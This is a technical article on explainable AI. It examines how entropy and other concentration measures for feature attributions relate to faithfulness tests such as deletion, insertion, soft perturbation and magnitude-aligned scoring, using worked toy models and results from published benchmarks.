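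Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, use entropy within patches to describe how a heatmap is organised. They divide the heatmap into K patches and consider only the pixels that remain after thresholding. For each patch, they calculate the entropy of the shares within it and divide by ln n, where n is the number of remaining pixels in the patch. They count patches with one remaining pixel or none as 0 and average the result over all K patches:

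local entropy = (1/K) × Σ H_g / ln n_g

Every patch has the same weight here, whereas the second part of the decomposition above gives more weight to patches with more influence.

Karagoz and colleagues interpret low values as coherent patterns and high values as scattered or noisy ones, but simple cases can give the opposite result. If we divide the earlier 10 by 10 picture into 25 patches of 2 by 2, the solid block has a local entropy of 0.12, because three of its patches contain several equal scores and so have the maximum entropy. In the even grid, no patch has more than one remaining pixel, so the local entropy is 0 and the scattered pixels seem more coherent than the block.

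They combine local entropy with the boundary mass ratio, which is the fraction of the remaining total score that lies on the edge of the highlighted area. This ratio is 0.89 for the block and 1 for the grid. They use the two measures to define four types of heatmap: region, boundary, spread and scatter. Among 15 methods, Grad-CAM and its relatives consistently produced region patterns, while Integrated Gradients produced boundary or scatter patterns depending on the dataset.

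### One prediction or a whole dataset

Suppose a model has two inputs. For half of the examples it relies only on the first, and for the other half only on the second. Each example's attribution vector then has an entropy of 0. But averaging the shares over the dataset gives (½, ½), which has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the maximum for two inputs.

| Shares in the dataset | Average of the entropies | Entropy of the average shares |
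|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for every example | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) for half, (0, 1) for half | 0 | 0.693 |
| (½, ½) for every example | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The entropy of the average shares is never lower than the average of the entropies, because the curve −p ln p bends downwards. The curve is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 but 0.347 at p = 0.5, so averaging a share of 0 with a share of 1 raises that input's contribution to the entropy from 0 to 0.347.

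We can also calculate the gap exactly. Let p_i(e) be the share of input i on example e, and let m_i be its average over n examples. Then

entropy of the average − average entropy = (1/n) × Σ_e Σ_i p_i(e) × ln(p_i(e) / m_i)

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one example's shares are from the average. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the example's shares equal the average. The gap therefore measures how much explanations vary across the dataset. Reporting both the gap and the average entropy would distinguish all three rows of the table.

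Researchers usually average absolute scores and then calculate shares, which gives more weight to examples with large scores. The entropy of these shares can be lower than the average entropy of the examples. Suppose two examples have scores (10, 0) and (0.1, 0.1). Their entropies are 0 and 0.693, which average 0.347. The average scores are (5.05, 0.05), and their shares have an entropy of 0.055, because the second example has almost no effect on the average scores.

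These differences matter for measures that describe a whole model with one number. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists such a measure, Global Feature Importance Spread, which starts from one overall importance value per input. It converts these values to shares, calculates their entropy, and treats lower entropy as a sign of a more explainable model. To make the result easier to interpret, the entry suggests comparing the shares with equal shares, using an entropy ratio, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Gini coefficient. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares equals the Theil index. The catalogue states that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the measures it lists.

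Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, define a version that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. This is the same gap as above, calculated between the model's own shares and equal shares. Despite the name "spread", the value is 0 when all inputs are equally important and rises as importance becomes more concentrated. They give its range as 0 to 1, but with base-2 logarithms its maximum is 0.55 for a model with 4 inputs and 0.89 for one with 30. Comparing models with different numbers of inputs can therefore mislead.

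A model can score badly on such a measure even if each of its predictions is easy to explain. Suppose two models assess loan applications. The first relies equally on income and debt for every applicant. The second relies only on income for employees and only on debt for self-employed people, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. Averaged over the dataset, income and debt are equally important to both models, so both get the worst possible score, even though a single input explains each of the second model's predictions.

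Munoz and colleagues propose other measures that can reveal this difference. Importance Stability takes the variance of each input's share across examples, divides it by the largest variance possible given that input's average share, subtracts the result from 1, and averages over the inputs. It is 1 for the first loan model, where the shares never change, and 0 for the second, where they change as much as possible.

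Another of their measures, Rank Alignment, compares the most important inputs for the whole dataset with those for subgroups, such as examples with the same predicted label. It can detect differences in the model's behaviour only if the subgroups separate the examples on which it behaves differently. If a model relies on different inputs for self-employed applicants, but they make up half of both the approved and the rejected applicants, comparing those two groups would not reveal this.

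Hill, Bone and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport*, directly measure how varied a method's explanations are across examples. Their measure, Wasserstein Globalness, ranges between two extremes: the method gives every example the same explanation, or it gives each example a different one, with the explanations uniformly distributed. They recommend using it to compare and select attribution methods, since two methods can differ in how varied their explanations are on the same dataset.

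Averaging also assumes that an input means the same thing in every example. This is reasonable for a table, where the third column might always be income, but not for photographs. If each heatmap highlights a dog that appears in a different place, the average heatmap is dispersed even though each one is concentrated.

For text, *DocXEval* avoids this problem by counting words instead of positions. It takes the top 1% of words in each document and counts how often each word appears among them. Words such as "the" dominated the counts in every dataset, perhaps largely because they are so common. In a collection of tobacco industry documents, "tobacco" and "cigarette" were often among the top words for several types of document, which is suspicious because neither word has an obvious connection to whether a document is, for example, a letter or a budget.

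## How tests of faithfulness respond to concentrated and spread-out scores

Some tests of faithfulness use only how the scores rank the inputs, so their results don't depend on how concentrated the scores are. Others also use the sizes of the scores, and several of these favour spread-out or concentrated explanations for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

The tests are easier to compare on a small model, F = 8x_1 + x_2 + x_3, which does not depend on its fourth input. All four inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, so the correct scores are A = (8, 1, 1, 0).

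### Deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a pair of tests for heatmaps. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Sort the inputs from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the first input with its baseline value, run the model and record the output.
3. Do the same with the next input, leaving the earlier ones at their baseline values, and continue until none are left.
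4. Plot the output against the fraction of inputs removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is better, because the output should fall quickly if the top inputs matter. For A, the output falls from 10 to 2, then to 1, 0 and 0. As fractions of the original output, these values give an area of 0.2. Removing the inputs in the reverse order gives 0.8.

The insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the inputs in the same order, so a large area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start it from a blurred photograph because pixels added to a plain canvas can create false evidence, such as an oval patch that might look like a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the k most important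 inputs is the same as removing all the others. Insertion is therefore the same as deletion with the least important inputs removed first, provided both tests use the same baseline and change one input per step.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) reports a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross, and takes this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird at all. This is exact only if the output stays high and then drops all at once. A steady decline that reaches zero after 54% of the pixels are removed has the same area.

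The scores affect these tests only through the sorting in step 1. Taking the square roots of A gives (2.83, 1, 1, 0) and raises the effective number of inputs from 1.89 to 2.63. Squaring A lowers it to 1.17. The order is the same in all three cases, so the area is always 0.2. With four different non-zero scores, raising them to a power close to 0 would bring the effective number close to 4, and a very large power would bring it close to 1. Concentration by itself therefore can't raise or lower a deletion or insertion score. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for linear models, a ranking gets the best possible deletion score if and only if it orders the inputs by weight, and that this ranking is also best for insertion.

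The area does depend on how concentrated the model's own reliance is. In a model that adds up non-negative contributions, removing the top k inputs leaves a fraction of the output equal to 1 minus their share of the total. Averaged over k, this gives a smallest possible area of (1 − G)/2, where G is the Gini index of the true contributions. For our model G is 0.6, so the best possible area is 0.2. If the model relied equally on all four inputs, the area would be 0.5 for every ranking. A and C = (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) would then get the same deletion score, although C would be correct and A badly wrong. Differences in deletion scores between photographs or models therefore partly reflect how many inputs each prediction depends on.

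Concentration can still affect the result if it changes the ranking. Setting all but the largest score in A to zero gives (8, 0, 0, 0), which leaves the order of the last three inputs to chance. The average area over the possible orders rises from 0.2 to 0.225. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) found this effect in heatmaps where 6–50% of the pixels had scores of exactly zero. It compared two sets of scores that differed only by a positive factor for each image, so their results should have been identical. The results matched early in the deletion test but differed by about 1% after 80% of the pixels were deleted and by 2% after 90%, because tied pixels were deleted in a different order.

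Changing the resolution of a heatmap also changes the ranking of the pixels, so it can change the deletion and insertion scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) scored the cells of a grid on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and varied the size of the grid. As the grid became finer and the heatmaps sharper, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, while the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. A method with sharp heatmaps may therefore look better or worse depending on which of the two tests a study reports.

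Since the tests need only a ranking, a method can optimise the ranking directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) replaces the sorting step with a smooth approximation and trains an attribution method on the deletion and insertion scores. Good test results from such a method are little evidence that the sizes of its attribution scores are meaningful.

The altered images are a separate problem because they can be unlike any the network saw in training. *AttributionLab* (2023) simulated the effect of such inputs and found that it changed how the insertion test ranked attribution methods.

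### Correlation with random subsets

Bhatt and colleagues use a test that takes the sizes of the scores into account. It draws many random subsets of the inputs, all of the same size. For each subset S, it adds up the scores in S, sets those inputs to their baseline values, and records how far the output falls. The result is the Pearson correlation between the two quantities:

faithfulness = corr over S of (Σ_{i in S} a_i, F(x) − F(x with S at baseline))

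We can see how this differs from deletion by applying both tests to five sets of scores for F = 8x_1 + x_2 + x_3, using every pair of inputs as a subset. The last column shows infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey describe. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual fall in output, so 0 is best.

| Scores | Effective number | Deletion area | Correlation | Infidelity |
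|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.89 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| A divided by 10 | 1.89 | 0.2 | 1 | 31.3 |
| Square roots of A | 2.63 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 13.4 |
| Squares of A | 1.17 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 1,568 |
| A with 10 added to each score | 3.88 | 0.2 | 1 | 400 |

The correlation falls slightly for the square roots and the squares, so it depends on more than the order of the scores. But it stays at 1 for the last row, which gives 10 units of influence to an input that has no effect on the model's output. Because every subset has the same size, adding 10 to each score adds the same amount to every sum, which doesn't change the correlation. Only infidelity depends on both the total and how it is divided among the inputs.

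The correlation is undefined for some dispersed explanations. Suppose F = x_1 + ... + x_10, with all ten inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. Every input contributes exactly 1, so the correct scores are all equal and have the highest possible entropy. For every subset of three inputs, the scores add up to 3, and resetting those inputs to the baseline lowers the output by 3. Neither quantity varies, so the formula for the correlation gives 0/0. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes that the correlation is defined only when both quantities have positive variance. The correlation is also undefined for every other explanation of this prediction, because the output falls by the same amount whatever the scores are.

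Bhatt and colleagues accept that an explanation with equal scores can be faithful. But under their definition, the faithfulness of such an explanation is undefined for every model, because the sum over a fixed number of equal scores is always the same.

Nearly equal contributions are more troublesome, because the test then returns a number that can mislead. Suppose five of the ten inputs contribute 1.01 each and the other five contribute 0.99. An explanation that swaps these two values is off by only 0.02 for each input, but its correlation with the true contributions is −1. An explanation that scores the first five inputs 1 and the rest 0 has a correlation of 1, although it leaves out about half of what the model used. When influence is nearly uniform, the test measures only whether the scores follow the small differences between inputs, so it can rate a wrong, concentrated explanation far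 above one that is nearly correct.

Sampling adds to the problem because, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge, a sample of subsets may not give an accurate estimate. *VARSHAP* (2025), for example, used 100 draws of six inputs. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from 100 draws has a standard error of about 0.1.

A study that leaves out undefined cases removes exactly the predictions with the most evenly spread influence, so its average describes only the rest. For the sum of ten inputs, drawing subsets of different sizes would avoid the undefined result, since larger subsets would have both larger total scores and larger falls in output. Infidelity is also defined for this sum, and it is 0 for the correct scores.

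### Soft perturbation

Two common tests for text use the top-scoring words. Comprehensiveness removes those words and measures the drop in the predicted label's probability, while sufficiency keeps only those words and measures how much of the probability remains. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, object that these tests treat all the selected words alike. If two methods both pick "like" and "movie" as the top two words, they get the same result, even if their scores for those words are very different.

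Their alternative uses the scores as probabilities. The test randomly sets some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. A score of 0.8 means that each number has an 80% chance of staying. There are two versions:

- **Soft-NS** (soft normalised sufficiency) keeps numbers with probability a_i. The result is 1 if the label's probability doesn't fall and 0 if it falls as far as it would with the whole input set to zero.
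- **Soft-NC** (soft normalised comprehensiveness) keeps them with probability 1 − a_i, so high-scoring words lose the most. The result is the fall in probability divided by the fall with the whole input set to zero.

Zhao and Aletras measured how often these tests scored a real explanation above a random one, across four tasks and five attribution methods. Soft-NC did so in 52.9% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the original comprehensiveness test. Soft-NS did so in 46.2%, compared with 34.9% for sufficiency. These are clear improvements, but choosing at random would succeed 50% of the time. Ties count as failures, which may partly explain the low rates.

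Using scores as probabilities makes the test depend on their average size. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, study a later version of the test for language models, which keeps or removes whole words. The expected number of words Soft-NS keeps is the sum of the scores, so a method with larger scores keeps more of the text and does better for that reason alone.

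This bias can favour dispersed scores. The scores must lie between 0 and 1, and dividing them by the largest is one way to ensure this. A becomes (1, 0.125, 0.125, 0) and keeps 1.25 words on average. C becomes (1, 1, 1, 1) and keeps all four, so its Soft-NS is a perfect 1 for any model. Its Soft-NC is also 1, because Soft-NC removes all four words. With this scaling, the expected number of words kept is 1 divided by the largest share, which is one of the effective numbers of inputs.

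Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average score equals a target π. For the scores (1, 0.125, 0.125, 0) and a target of 0.5, α is 1/3 and the scores become (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0). They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples each time, and report the area under the resulting curve.

The table shows Soft-NS before and after the correction for film reviews classified by Llama-3.1-8B. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own attribution method, which combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a word's internal representation to zero, and DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a baseline input. The two versions of Soft-NS have different scales, so only the ranking of the methods can be compared between them.

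| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Before the correction, random scores ranked second of the eight methods, while attention and Value Zeroing, which kept the fewest words, ranked seventh and eighth. After the correction, attention ranked first, Value Zeroing second, and random scores last.

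The correction also removes some of the information that soft perturbation was meant to use. The square roots of A, A itself and the squares of A are powers of one another, so they become the same vector once each has its own α. Their different effective numbers (2.63, 1.89 and 1.17) then do not affect the result, as with deletion.

Even after the correction, random scores do not always come last. On corrected Soft-NC, random scores outperform Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and both simpler gradient methods for the same film reviews. With another model, Mistral-7B, they outperform all eight real methods on a set of single sentences from reviews. Either those methods were no better than chance at finding words whose removal matters, or the test still has a flaw. Huang and Chan note that most methods outperform random scores only when the target is above 0.5, and they are unsure why.

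They also checked whether explanations do well on the corrected tests just because they are dispersed. Random scores were the most uniform but did poorly overall, so dispersion alone is not enough for a good result. It might still help a method that partly identifies the right words. Grad-ELLM produces fairly dispersed scores and had the best average on corrected Soft-NC, but this is weak evidence either way, because Huang and Chan chose how many of the network's layers it uses based on its performance on these same tests.

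Grad-ELLM did less well on deletion and insertion. Huang and Chan attribute this to its dispersed scores, since a little noise can swap the order of scores that are close together. A version with more concentrated scores did better on both tests with Llama, but there was little difference with Mistral. More concentrated scores can therefore accompany better results on tests that use only the ranking, because the ranking is more stable.

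### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, a 2024 conference paper, keep the deletion and insertion procedures but add a penalty that depends on the sizes of the scores. After each step of the insertion test, they compare two numbers between 0 and 1. The model response is the output so far, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The density response is the share of the total absolute score that belongs to the inputs inserted so far, which is the top-k share. The penalty is the absolute difference between the two:

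insertion score = area under the model response − area between the two curves

For deletion, they add the penalty instead, since lower scores are better.

For F = 8x_1 + x_2 + x_3, both curves for A rise through 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so there is no penalty and the test result is 0.80. The result falls to 0.74 if we square the scores in A, 0.72 if we take their square roots, and 0.56 if we add 10 to each. Unlike deletion, the test penalises scores that are too concentrated or too spread out for the model. If the model relied equally on all four inputs, C would get 0.50 and A only 0.20. Despite its name, the test doesn't depend on total magnitude, which Walker and colleagues consider desirable. Dividing A by 10 leaves the shares unchanged, so the result is still 0.80.

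They report that their measure is 4 times as sensitive to changes in the scores as existing tests, twice as consistent and 1.6 times as robust to the choice of baseline. To test sensitivity, they added either a constant or random noise to the scores for 1,000 images from each of two datasets. Adding a constant of up to half the largest score changed all three versions of their measure. It had no effect on the five order-based measures they tested, which they also prove mathematically. A test is consistent if it ranks the same attribution methods in the same order from one image to the next. For ResNet101 on ImageNet, agreement across 5,000 images rose from 0.378 with ordinary deletion to 0.678 with the new version, where 1 is perfect agreement.

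A test can be consistent because it measures something other than faithfulness, and one of the paper's examples suggests how. For a photograph of a warplane, ordinary insertion gave 0.992 to a noisy heatmap and 0.975 to a sharper one. After penalties of 0.183 and 0.067, the sharper heatmap scored higher, at 0.908 against 0.809. An area of 0.992 means that the classifier recognised the plane almost as soon as the first pixels appeared. When the model's curve rises that early, the density curve usually lies below it, and subtracting the gap between them leaves only the area under the density curve, which is (1 + G)/2, where G is the heatmap's Gini index. If the density curve lay below the model's curve at every step, the final scores would correspond to Gini indices of 0.62 and 0.82, and would depend on the model only because it made the curve rise early.

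Walker and colleagues consider the sharper heatmap better because the two are nearly identical except for the noise. That is a judgement about how the heatmaps look, and the test alone doesn't show that the network ignored the noisy pixels.

### Naive heatmaps with good scores

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) shows that naive heatmaps can pass even a test that combines faithfulness with a measure of simplicity, where an explanation has to do well on both. The paper studies measures for class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM, with all scores rescaled to between 0 and 1.

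One of these measures, Average Drop, multiplies each pixel of the photograph by its score and records how far the probability of the label falls. A heatmap of all ones leaves the photograph unchanged, so it gets a perfect result. Another measure, called "complexity", is meant to penalise heatmaps like this. Domeniconi and colleagues describe it as the fraction of the heatmap that is active and write it as an L1 norm. Its later use requires a value between 0 and 1, so it must be the mean score. This makes it a magnitude measure, although Bhatt and colleagues use the same name for their entropy measure. A heatmap with 0.01 everywhere has a very low mean score but the highest possible entropy.

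The measure ADCC is the harmonic mean of 1 minus Average Drop, 1 minus complexity, and coherency. Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap and a second heatmap calculated from the masked photograph. Domeniconi and colleagues tested ADCC with three naive heatmaps, including HalfCAM, which sets one pixel to 0, one to 1 and the rest to 0.5. HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC scores were comparable to those of real methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks.

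HalfCAM halves the brightness of nearly every pixel, which may hardly affect a classifier, so Average Drop can be close to 0. Its complexity is 0.5. If the two pixels it doesn't halve stay in the same places, the heatmap is the same for every photograph, so its coherency is 1. With no drop in probability, ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. Measured by attribution entropy, HalfCAM's heatmap would be almost as complex as possible. A heatmap with 1 on 60% of the pixels and 0 on the rest is more concentrated, but its complexity as ADCC measures it is higher, at 0.6.

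Domeniconi and colleagues replace Average Drop with ROAD, which removes the most relevant pixels first in one run and the least relevant first in another, then measures the difference between the outputs. It fills in the removed pixels with a noisy blend of the surrounding ones. All three naive heatmaps scored low on both ROAD and the new combined metric, ARCC.

ROAD uses only the ranking of the scores. When the researchers raised every score in a Grad-CAM++ heatmap to the power 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. They count this as an advantage of ARCC. But ARCC is partly based on the mean score, which rises under this change whatever the model relied on, so the fall alone doesn't show that ARCC measures faithfulness.

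Stronger evidence comes from networks trained to name coloured shapes placed on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. The backgrounds carried no information about the label, so the correct heatmap was the shape itself. ARCC correlated best with how closely heatmaps matched the shapes. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets. The shapes cover a limited area and some are very small, so a measure that rewards a low mean score has an advantage on the shape dataset that it might not have on photographs where the evidence fills the frame.

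## Whether concentrated explanations are more faithful

Researchers often count low entropy in an explanation's favour. Some mean only that short explanations are easier to read. Others treat concentration as a sign of faithfulness, and the argument for this has four steps:

1. A model relies on only a few inputs for any one prediction.
2. A faithful explanation therefore gives large scores to those inputs and scores near zero to the rest.
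3. Noise in an attribution method spreads small scores over many irrelevant inputs.
4. Lower entropy therefore suggests less noise and a more faithful explanation.

The first three steps are true of only some models and methods. Even where they are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because entropy doesn't depend on which inputs have the large scores.

### Models that rely on many inputs

The earlier model F = x_1 + ... + x_10 is like a scorecard that awards one point for each of ten conditions. With all ten inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the explanation (10, 0, ..., 0) has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, but it is false. Removing any one input lowers the output by 1, whereas the explanation implies that removing the first would lower it by 10 and removing any other would change nothing.

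We can measure the error by removing each input on its own, squaring the difference between its score and the fall in output, and averaging over the ten inputs:

| Scores | Effective number | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for one input, 0 for nine | 1 | 9 |
| 2 for five inputs, 0 for five | 5 | 1 |
| 1 for every input | 10 | 0 |

For any non-negative scores that add up to 10, this error equals 10/N₂ − 1, where N₂ is the effective number based on squared shares. For this model, scores that are more concentrated by that measure therefore always have a larger error. Checking completeness can't detect this error, since the scores in every row add up to the change in output. A deletion test can't detect it either, because every order of removal gives the same area.

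Some evidence suggests that more complicated models also depend on many inputs. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other inputs take. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), who study shorter alternatives, note that these sets often contain too many inputs for people to follow. The guarantee is strict, so an input may have to be in the set even if it matters only in rare cases. Still, we can't assume without checking that a model relies on few inputs.

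### Concentration on the wrong inputs

The model F = 8x_1 + x_2 + x_3 relies mainly on x_1, and the correct scores for the four inputs are A = (8, 1, 1, 0). The scores (0, 1, 1, 8) have the same entropy, but they give most of the influence to x_4, which the model doesn't use. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, even for a model whose faithful explanation has low entropy.

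An attribution method's own rules can also concentrate the scores. An early example is guided backpropagation, an image method from the mid-2010s known for its sharp heatmaps. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary gradient calculation works backwards through the network and blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the gradient itself is negative.

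We can see the effect in F = 5 ReLU(x_1) − 5 ReLU(x_2), with both inputs at 1. The gradient is (5, −5), while guided backpropagation gives (5, 0), so the effective number falls from 2 to 1. Yet setting x_1 to zero would lower the output by 5, and setting x_2 to zero would raise it by 5. The lower entropy comes from guided backpropagation's rule of discarding negative gradients, not from the model. The scores may still be useful for seeing only the inputs that raised the output, but they don't show that the model relied on one input.

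### Noise can raise or lower entropy

Noise sometimes spreads influence. In the earlier example of a 1,000-word text, one word has half the influence and the effective number is 63. If the other 999 scores are noise, removing them would lower the effective number to 1 and make the explanation more accurate, as the argument predicts.

For the sum of ten equal inputs, noise has the opposite effect. Entropy is highest when all scores are equal, so any noise that makes them unequal lowers it. If noise raises five of the scores from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the other five to 0.5, the effective number falls from 10 to 8.8.

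A fall in entropy also doesn't show that anyone has removed noise. Squaring the scores in A lowers the entropy, although A was already correct. Setting small scores to zero lowers it too, whether those scores were noise or real contributions. We would have to run the model to find out which they were.

### Redundant inputs

When two inputs carry the same information, there may be no single correct explanation to compare with. Suppose a film review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and a classifier needs only one of these words to label the review negative. A simple version is F = max(x_1, x_2), with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 unless we remove both inputs. Several sets of scores are defensible:

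| Scores | Effective number | Argument for them |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | The first input alone preserves the output |
| (0, 1) | 1 | The second input alone preserves the output |
| (½, ½) | 2 | These are the Shapley values, which treat interchangeable inputs equally |
| (1, 1) | 2 | Adding either input to the baseline raises the output by 1 |
| (0, 0) | Undefined | Removing either input on its own changes nothing |

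The explanations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equally low entropy, though they attribute the label to different inputs. Whether a concentrated explanation is good enough depends on the purpose. Here, (1, 0) gives one sufficient reason for the label, but it doesn't help someone change the label by editing the review, because deleting "dreadful" leaves the label the same.

Tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results here for the same reason. If we keep only the inputs with non-zero scores, the output stays the same for both (1, 0) and (½, ½), so both explanations pass a test of sufficiency. If we remove those inputs instead, the output falls to 0 for (½, ½) but stays at 1 for (1, 0), so the concentrated explanation fails a test of comprehensiveness.

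Concentrated explanations of redundant inputs can also be unstable. With inputs of 1.01 and 1, Integrated Gradients gives (1.01, 0). If we swap the two values, it gives (0, 1.01), although the output is the same and the inputs have barely changed. Both vectors satisfy completeness and have zero entropy. The Shapley values change only from about (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51).

### Lowering entropy by combining explanations

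Bhatt and colleagues proposed combining the results of several attribution methods into one explanation with lower entropy. The simplest way is to average them, and they prove that the averaged explanation is never farther from the best possible explanation than the individual explanations are on average. One of the individual explanations may still be closer than the averaged one.

Averaging the scores from different explanation methods can raise the entropy, as the paper's own example shows. One method gives the scores [−1, 0] and another gives [0, 1]. Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, [−0.5, 0.5], has the maximum entropy for two inputs, ln 2. Each method attributes all the influence to a different input, and the average spreads it over both.

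Bhatt and colleagues therefore designed two searches for a combination whose entropy is no higher than that of any candidate:

- **The step-by-step search** starts from each candidate and moves towards the average, changing one score at a time by a small amount and only when this lowers the entropy. It also starts from the average and moves towards each candidate in the same way. The result is the end point with the lowest entropy.
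- **Region shrinking** takes every pair of candidates and finds the mixture of the two with the lowest entropy. These mixtures become the new candidates, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds.

For [−1, 0] and [0, 1], both searches end at one of the two original explanations, because every mixture has a higher entropy. The calculation doesn't favour either original. If [−1, 0] is correct, choosing it gives an error of 0, choosing [0, 1] gives 1.41, and averaging the two gives 0.71. But if the model relied equally on both inputs and [−0.5, 0.5] is correct, the average has no error and either original has an error of 0.71.

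Both searches use only the explanation vectors and never run the model, so they would return the same result for any model that produced the same candidates. Even one extra run, on the baseline, could be more informative. If the scores should add up to the change in output, the three vectors imply changes of −1, 1 and 0, and that run would show which total is right.

If all scores are non-negative, region shrinking can only return one of the original candidates or a rescaled equivalent. The shares of a mixture are a weighted average of the two candidates' shares, so its entropy is never below the lower of theirs. With mixed signs, the search can create a new explanation by cancelling scores. For [2, 1] and [2, −1], it finds the midpoint, [2, 0], which has an entropy of 0. Both candidates give the second input some influence, but in opposite directions, and the result gives it none.

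The step-by-step search can increase concentration even when the methods agree on each input's share of the influence. Suppose two methods give scores of [8, 4] and [4, 2], so both assign two-thirds of the influence to the first input. Their average is [6, 3]. Starting from [4, 2], the search raises the first score to 6 but leaves the second at 2, because raising it would increase the entropy. The result, [6, 2], assigns three-quarters of the influence to the first input, a larger share than either method gives it.

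Bhatt and colleagues don't claim that lower entropy makes an explanation more faithful, and they describe faithfulness as "hard to codify and even harder to aggregate". Their searches suit someone who already trusts all the candidate explanations and wants the simplest combination of them.

### Benchmarks that measured both properties

Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for graph neural networks. These networks make predictions about linked items, called nodes. For example, they can predict the topic of a scientific paper in a citation network. The researchers tested nine attribution methods on four types of graph neural network. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the feature values outside the explanation with random ones and recorded how often the prediction stayed the same. They measured concentration by the entropy of the attribution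 scores over the nodes.

Two of the methods, Zorro and PGM-Explainer, select a set of inputs without weighting them. The entropy of such a set is the logarithm of its size, so lower entropy means fewer inputs. On three citation datasets, Zorro preserved 96% or 97% of predictions with every type of network, while PGM-Explainer preserved between 60% and 96%. Rathee and colleagues report that Zorro also had the lower entropy with three of the four types, so in this comparison the more concentrated explanations were mostly the more faithful ones.

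With the fourth type, called GIN, PGM-Explainer's explanations had lower entropy than Zorro's but were less faithful, preserving only 60–74% of predictions compared with 96–97%. Among methods that give graded scores, none was consistently the most concentrated, but faithfulness differed greatly. GNNExplainer preserved 51–73% of predictions, while plain gradients preserved 15–43%, almost the same as an empty explanation that randomised every feature.

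Rathee and colleagues recommend reading the two measures together for a different reason: an explanation that includes the whole input always preserves the prediction, so a test like theirs can give high scores to dispersed explanations. Entropy is a useful check against that trivial solution, but it doesn't replace the test.

Another experiment in the benchmark shows that an explanation can be too short. The researchers took papers that a network had misclassified, linked each one to ten training papers with the correct label, and retrained the network. Most of the misclassified papers then got the right label, which suggests that the network used the new links. A good explanation should therefore include those ten papers, but a list of five can contain at most half of them, however concentrated it is. GNNExplainer's results improved considerably when its list grew to 15 nodes, then worsened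 as more irrelevant nodes were added. On one dataset, the top 20 nodes contained 84% of the added links for one type of network.

#### Concentration and faithfulness in document models

The most extensive comparison is *DocXEval*, published in October 2026. It applied 13 attribution methods to four models and eight collections of documents, then ranked the methods on each measure and averaged the ranks. The faithfulness measures included several tests that remove or restore inputs. The complexity measures included entropy, the Gini index, the fraction of inputs with a share above 0.001, and effective complexity.

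| Method | Among the best four for complexity | Among the best four for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Yes | Yes |
| Raw attention | Yes | Yes |
| Feature ablation | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | Yes | No |
| Integrated Gradients | No | Yes |

Feature ablation replaces one word or image patch at a time with its baseline, while occlusion moves a window over several words. Three methods did well on both faithfulness and complexity. KernelSHAP also fits the argument about noise, since it was clearly the worst method for complexity and did poorly on faithfulness. The researchers point out that it had only 200 samples to estimate Shapley values for hundreds or thousands of inputs, which is far too few to be reliable.

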